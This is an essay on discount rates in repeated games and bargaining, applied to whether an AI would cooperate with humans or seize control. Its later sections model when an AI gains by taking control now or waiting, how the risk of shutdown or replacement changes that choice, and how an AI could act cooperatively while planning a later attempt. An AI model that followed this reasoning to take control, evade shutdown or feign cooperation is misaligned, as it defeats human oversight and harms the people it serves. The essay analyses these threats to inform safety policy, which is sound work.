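Giving the impatient agent the first two periods makes both better off than an equal split. Those periods hold 75% of the value for the impatient agent and only 19% for the patient one. If the agents had the same discount factor, their values would always add up to 1, so one could gain only if the other lost.

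*Repeated Games with Endogenous Discounting* (Kochov and Song, 2020) describes the impatient player as borrowing from the patient one and repaying later. *Repeated Games with Differential Time Preferences* (Lehrer and Pauzner, 1999) showed that such trades can give players combinations of payoffs that they couldn't reach with equal discount factors. Fujishige and Chen (2013) proved for two players that the possible gains grow as the game gets longer.

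Over long periods, the gains from trade can be very large, because a civilization that neglects the far future should be willing to sell its share of it for very little. Suppose two civilizations are dividing a galaxy's output, and one discounts at 1% a year while the other discounts at 0.0001%. If the first takes everything for a thousand years and the second takes everything afterwards, each gets at least 99.9% of the value it places on owning all the output forever.

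People readily find these trades. In *Coordination with Differential Time Preferences* (Agranov, Kim and Yariv, 2023), pairs of players had to agree on one of two outcomes in each round. One outcome gave 6 to the first player and 1 to the second, and the other gave the reverse. If they failed to agree, both got nothing. After each round, the impatient player had a 30% chance of remaining in the game and the patient player had a 90% chance. In nearly all the games, the impatient player took the 6 for the first two or three rounds and the patient player took it from then on.

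But this experiment hardly tested whether people keep such promises, because the impatient player still got 1 per round in the second phase and would have got nothing by rebelling. By round four, the impatient player's choices also had only a 2.7% chance of still earning anything.

### Why the impatient agent may break the deal

In the trade between the agents with γ = 0.5 and 0.9, the impatient agent receives all of its promised share in the first two periods. After that, the deal gives it nothing more, so it will break the deal if it gains anything by doing so. The patient agent can foresee this and may refuse to lend.

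More patience doesn't solve the problem. If both agents halve their discount rates, they can stretch the same deal over twice as many years, but the impatient agent still ends up with nothing to lose. Lehrer and Pauzner found that many trades of this kind can't be sustained in equilibrium, however patient the players are, even when both would gain overall.

In *Repeated Games Without Public Randomization*, Dasgupta and Ghosh (2019) explain that a deal must, at every date, leave each player with a *remaining* payoff at least as good as its fallback, which is what it could secure if cooperation broke down. Suppose a breakdown would cause a conflict that left each agent with 0.2 units per period. The impatient agent could then take everything in the first two periods and 0.2 units in every later one. This deal is worth 0.80 to the impatient agent and 0.65 to the patient one, so both still do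 better than with an equal split, and neither gains by starting the conflict.

If a breakdown would only restore the equal split, no self-enforcing deal can make both agents better off. The impatient agent would never accept a future worth less than 0.5 to it, so it could not repay what it borrowed. The threat of a costly conflict makes lending possible here, much as the threat of permanent defection sustains cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma.

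Otherwise the agents need outside enforcement, such as a court that will transfer the resource on the agreed date, or collateral that the impatient agent will lose if it defaults. An AI could also bind itself through a self-modification that its partner can verify. Two spacefaring civilizations could avoid the debt by dividing space between them. The impatient one would take the nearby stars and the patient one the distant stars, which neither could reach for centuries anyway. The patient civilization would have to defend its territory, but it wouldn't have to trust the other to hand it over later.

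Deals that last for centuries also bind agents who never agreed to them. Foresight Institute's *Iterate the Game*, a book chapter on cooperation among future intelligences, argues that later generations will keep an inherited arrangement only if it offers them more than they could expect to gain by trying to overthrow it. If a civilization sells all the resources it will have after the year 3000, the people alive in 3001 must hand over those resources in return for what their ancestors consumed. They have a strong reason to refuse unless someone can force them to comply.

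## Would a patient AI cooperate with humans or wait for more power?

The threat of retaliation works only while the victim can still retaliate. An advanced AI that could permanently take control from humans might stop cooperating if it wanted control enough. One of the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's conditions for an AI to seek power is that it cares about consequences far enough ahead to gain the power and then use it. An AI that cares only about delivering coffee within five minutes has no reason to take over the world if that would take longer.

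Carlsmith considers the assumption that AIs will care about the distant future a weak point in the usual arguments that they will seek power. Companies want AIs that can carry out plans lasting a year or so, which is a reason to expect AIs to care about next year but gives little reason to think they will care about the year 3000.

### Impatience can deter an attempt or hasten it

Suppose an AI gets 0.1 units of value a year if it cooperates and 1 unit a year if it gains control. If it tries to take control and fails, it gets nothing from then on. An attempt that succeeds with probability p and pays nothing for the first L years is better than permanent cooperation if

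p·e^(−ρL) > 0.1

With p = 0.5 and L = 10, the AI would wait for more power if its discount rate ρ is below about 16% a year. A less patient AI would cooperate.

Now suppose that control would pay at once, and that the AI's chance of success will rise from 0.5 to 0.9 in twenty years. Acting now is worth 0.5/ρ. Cooperating for twenty years and then acting is worth

[0.1(1 − e^(−20ρ)) + 0.9e^(−20ρ)] / ρ

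which is more if ρ is below (ln 2)/20, or about 3.5%. Here a less patient AI would act sooner.

If the AI faces both the ten-year delay and the improving odds, its best plan changes three times as its discount rate rises:

| Discount rate per year | Best plan for the AI |
|---|---|
| Below 3.8% | Cooperate for twenty years, then try to take control |
| 3.8% to 15.7% | Try to take control now |
| 15.7% to 22% | Cooperate for twenty years, then try to take control |
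| Above 22% | Cooperate permanently |

In the third row, a 50% chance no longer justifies the ten-year delay, but a 90% chance does. A designer who raised an AI's discount rate from 2% to 10%, hoping that making it less patient would make it safer, could bring the attempt forward by twenty years.

Offering an AI better terms for cooperation may only delay its attempt to take control. Suppose cooperation is worth 0.6 a year to the AI, control is worth 1 a year starting immediately, and a failed attempt is worth nothing. The AI won't try now, when its chance of success is 50%. But in twenty years its chance will be 90%, and it will try then, whatever its discount rate, unless humans have raised the value of cooperation to at least 0.9 a year.

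The risk of being shut down also affects the choice. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) considers an AI that earns the same reward per step whether or not it has control. Until it takes control, humans may shut it down with probability p at each step. If the AI gives up only one step's reward to take control, it gains overall when its discount factor γ is above 1/(1 + √p). At a 1% risk per step, the threshold is about 0.91. If a step is a year, the AI gains by taking control at any discount rate below 9.5%.

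Saklakov assumes that the attempt always succeeds. If it succeeded only half the time and failure left the AI with nothing, the threshold would rise to about 0.9903, or a discount rate of just under 1%. His model also leaves out any gain from waiting, so we can't use it to determine whether a very patient AI would act now or later.

### Promises that a growing power can't make

Humans might also attack first if they expect the AI to become stronger. The political scientist James Fearon used this kind of commitment problem to explain why rational states sometimes fight even though a peaceful bargain would leave both better off. The side growing stronger can't credibly promise to keep today's bargain once it has the power to demand a better one.

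Suppose humans and an AI share one unit of resources a year. A conflict would permanently destroy 20% of the resources and give the rest to the winner. Humans would win a conflict today with probability 0.9, so they would expect 0.72 units a year from it and the AI would expect 0.08. Both sides would therefore prefer any lasting agreement that gave humans between 72% and 92% of the resources to a conflict.

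In ten years, the odds will be reversed. The AI will then expect 0.72 from a conflict and refuse to accept less, which leaves at most 0.28 for humans. Even if the AI lets humans have everything until then, peace is worth the same to them as a steady

1 − 0.72e^(−10ρ)

units a year. This is less than 0.72 if humans discount at less than 9.4% a year, so patient humans would attack at once. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, patience helps to sustain cooperation, but here it makes humans give more weight to the years after they have lost their advantage.

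Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, call this a Thucydides Trap, after the historian who blamed the Peloponnesian War on Sparta's fear of a growing Athens. The AI may sincerely want to promise humans 80% forever, but it would need some way to bind its later self, such as a change to its own goals that humans could verify.

Slowing the shift in power would also help. If the AI's chance of winning never rose above 35%, it could expect at most 0.28 from a conflict, so it could leave humans 0.72 every year and do no worse than by fighting. Humans would then have no reason to attack first, however patient they were.

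### Could a hostile AI wait for decades?

An AI whose power is growing has the opposite incentive, since each year of peace improves its position. The computer scientist Yampolskiy argues in *A rogue superintelligence could wait decades before striking* that a hostile AI might spend years or decades gaining resources and trust while people came to depend on it. He adds that a few decades might mean little to such an AI because it could be effectively immortal.

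An immortal AI can wait for more power but isn't necessarily willing to. If it discounts at 10% a year, it would give a benefit thirty years away only 5% of the weight of an immediate one. By Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, a highly intelligent AI could be impatient, although Yampolskiy notes that people often treat patience as a sign of intelligence.

Waiting also makes sense only if the AI expects not to be replaced in the meantime. Let h be the yearly risk that its developers replace it with a system that doesn't share its goals. If the AI doesn't discount at all, almost all the value lies in the years after it gains control, so it compares a 0.5 chance of gaining control now with a 0.9e^(−20h) chance in 20 years. It would rather act now if h is above about 2.9%. Developers often replace AI systems within a few years, so even a perfectly patient AI might have little reason to wait, unless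 it expected its successors to share its goals.

Other AIs may also overtake a patient AI. If it expects its rivals to grow faster, it is in the same position as the humans in Fearon's problem and has a reason to act before it loses its advantage.

An AI that is waiting until year 20 to take control could act until then exactly like one that will always cooperate, so its good behaviour in those years is weak evidence that it will keep cooperating. Good behaviour is stronger evidence if the AI passed up chances to take control that were as good as any it expected to get later.

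### Would trade and law be enough?

Matthew Barnett, who writes about the economics of AI, thinks that AIs with goals very different from ours would usually have good reasons to cooperate. He imagines an AI of roughly human ability that wants to make as many paperclips as possible. If it can't legally own anything, it may have to break the law to pursue its goal. If it can own property and trade, it can openly buy or make paperclips, without the risk that humans will shut it down for theft or violence.

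A critic replies that AIs would still commit crimes when doing so was profitable. Suppose a secret crime would double an AI's wealth, but there is a 40% chance that the authorities will catch it and take everything. If the AI cares only about its expected wealth, it should commit the crime, because its expected wealth would be 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 times what it has now.

But an AI that is caught also loses its future earnings. If these are worth F times its current wealth, obeying the law is better when

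1 + F > 0.6(2 + F)

or when F is above 0.5. For an AI that earns 5% of its current wealth each year, F is 0.05/ρ, so it will obey the law if it discounts at less than 10% a year. Patience therefore supports Barnett's case as long as the AI expects the law to remain in force and lawful work to keep paying.

The critic also objects that in Fearon's peaceful bargains, one side can get better terms by threatening the other, and that an AI could demand more after humans concede once. As AIs grew stronger, they would lose less in a conflict and humans would have less to offer them, so the bargains might eventually leave humans with nothing.

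Barnett answers that humans would also become less of a threat. Modern states have little reason to fight hunter-gatherers, who rarely get in their way. AIs might also protect weaker agents because they expect newer AIs to overtake them. Suppose an AI could gain 1 unit today by helping to seize human property, but doing so would weaken a rule that would protect 10 units of its own property in thirty years. If its choice decides whether the rule survives, it should leave human property alone at any discount rate below about 7.7%. If thousands of AIs each had only a small effect on the rule, each might take the unit and hope the others didn't.

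He also assumes that power will shift gradually and that no single AI, or united group of AIs, could overpower everyone else. His critics doubt that AIs would respect human property if they could divide it among themselves and still enforce the law against each other.

Even a peaceful outcome might give AIs nearly all the resources in space. Barnett finds this much less troubling than a violent takeover, and humans could still become far richer than they are now. But one of his critics considers the two outcomes about equally bad, because most of what the critic cares about depends on how those resources are used.

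### Rights to make contracts

Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue. They argue that without such rights, humans and AIs may be in a prisoner's dilemma. Each side gets 3,000 if they leave each other alone and 1,000 if both attack. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing.

Humans and an AI couldn't rely on a contract not to attack each other, because a successful attack would leave no court to enforce it. But courts can enforce ordinary contracts, such as one that gives an AI computing time in return for a vaccine. If each trade is worth 3 to each side, after 1,667 trades each side has gained more than the 5,000 it could have got by attacking.

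Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting and say that including it would generally just require more trades. This is true only if the two sides are patient enough. With a discount factor of γ per trade, an endless series of trades is worth 3/(1 − γ), which is more than 5,000 only if γ is above 0.9994. If they trade once a day, they can discount at up to 22% a year, and at 5% they need about 1,890 trades. If they trade once a year, their discount rate has to be below 0.06%, and at 5% even an endless series would be worth only about 62.

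The model also assumes that the winner of a conflict gets a single payoff of 5,000. If the winner could invest that at 5% a year, it would earn 250 a year forever. That is less than the 1,095 a year from daily trades but far more than the 3 a year from yearly trades. More patience would then make both conquest and trade more attractive.

Cooperation also depends on trade having no known end date. Salib and Goldstein think human work could remain valuable even if AIs became better than people at everything. An AI might hire people to maintain its servers because its own time was worth more elsewhere. They accept that trade could still end, for example if AIs needed the energy that keeps people alive. An AI that foresaw this would have less to lose by attacking.

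They say their proposal avoids the Thucydides Trap because trade makes both sides richer. In the earlier example, however, if the AI's chance of winning rose to 90% and humans didn't discount the future at all, trade would have to increase the total by at least 44% to remove humans' reason to attack first. The AI would also have to let humans keep everything above the 0.72 units it could get by fighting.

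Salib and Goldstein admit that rights could make matters worse by giving an AI time to grow until it no longer needs humans. They suggest forbidding AIs to invest in weapons or political influence, or to improve their own abilities without human oversight. Humans could also build better defences, which needn't guarantee victory as long as they ensure that an AI would lose a lot by attacking.

*Against Coercion* (2026) proposes more permanent rights for AIs, including inalienable ownership of their own weights (the numbers that store what they have learned) and of the computers they need to exist. One reason it gives for expecting a superintelligence to remain loyal after receiving these rights is that they would protect AIs from each other. Like Barnett's argument, this would matter little to an AI with no serious rivals.

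*AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) argues that emergency shutdown would be at least as safe and feasible if AIs had rights, because legal systems already have ways to resolve conflicts between rights. Due process might also make an AI more willing to cooperate. In Saklakov's model, cutting the risk of shutdown from 1% to 0.01% per step would raise the threshold for γ from 0.91 to 0.99. If a step is a year, AIs that discounted at between 1% and 9.5% would no longer gain by taking control.

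### Paying AIs that dislike risk

*Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), from the research group Forethought, proposes training AIs to prefer small, likely payments to a risky attempt at taking over the universe. Its main example is an AI that values wealth of w dollars at

u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w)

This AI's utility can never rise above 1, however rich it becomes. Suppose a rebellion has a 50% chance of giving it vast wealth and would otherwise leave it with nothing. Even if it thinks there is only a 51% chance that humans will keep their promise to pay, it will cooperate if they promise it about $394. An AI that valued every dollar equally would want more than half the universe, even if it fully trusted humans to pay.

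An offer of a few hundred dollars is also more credible to an AI than an offer of half the universe, because humans can build up a record of paying such small amounts. The AI still has reason to doubt any offer, since its developers control much of what it sees. *Risk-Averse AIs* suggests publishing the promises, never making fake offers through certain channels, and perhaps setting up a trust with a legal duty to pay.

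Patience makes such an AI *cheaper* to pay. These payments are all worth about $394 to it today:

| AI's discount rate per year | Daily wage, forever | One payment in 5 years | One payment in 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1¢ | $413 | $647 |
| 10% | 11¢ | $633 | $46,000 |
| 30% | 32¢ | $1,460 | $196 million |

In the earlier examples, a patient AI gave more weight to the centuries it could spend in control. Here that hardly matters, because $394 already provides 98% of the utility of owning everything. Patience still affects which jobs humans can pay for. Humans may need to delay payment for safety research until they can check the work, and an impatient AI would demand much more money to wait.

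The plan depends far more on the AI's power and its trust that humans will pay. If its chance of a successful rebellion rose to 90%, humans could still buy its cooperation for about $451, as long as it thought they were 91% likely to pay. If it thought they were 89% likely to pay, no sum would be enough. *Risk-Averse AIs* accepts that the plan would fail for AIs that were nearly certain to win. The hope is that humans can first pay less powerful AIs to reveal any hostile goals and help make later AIs safe.

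Nobody can safely test whether an AI trained on small gambles would keep the same attitude to risk when it had a real chance to take over. Researchers could instead train it on prizes below $1,000 and test it on prizes up to $100,000. Early experiments suggest that risk aversion carries over to much larger stakes, though imperfectly.

A risk-averse AI would also avoid most risky investments, so it would be unlikely to build up a fortune and gradually take control. But competition could favour AIs that were more willing to take risks, which might be much harder for humans to pay off.
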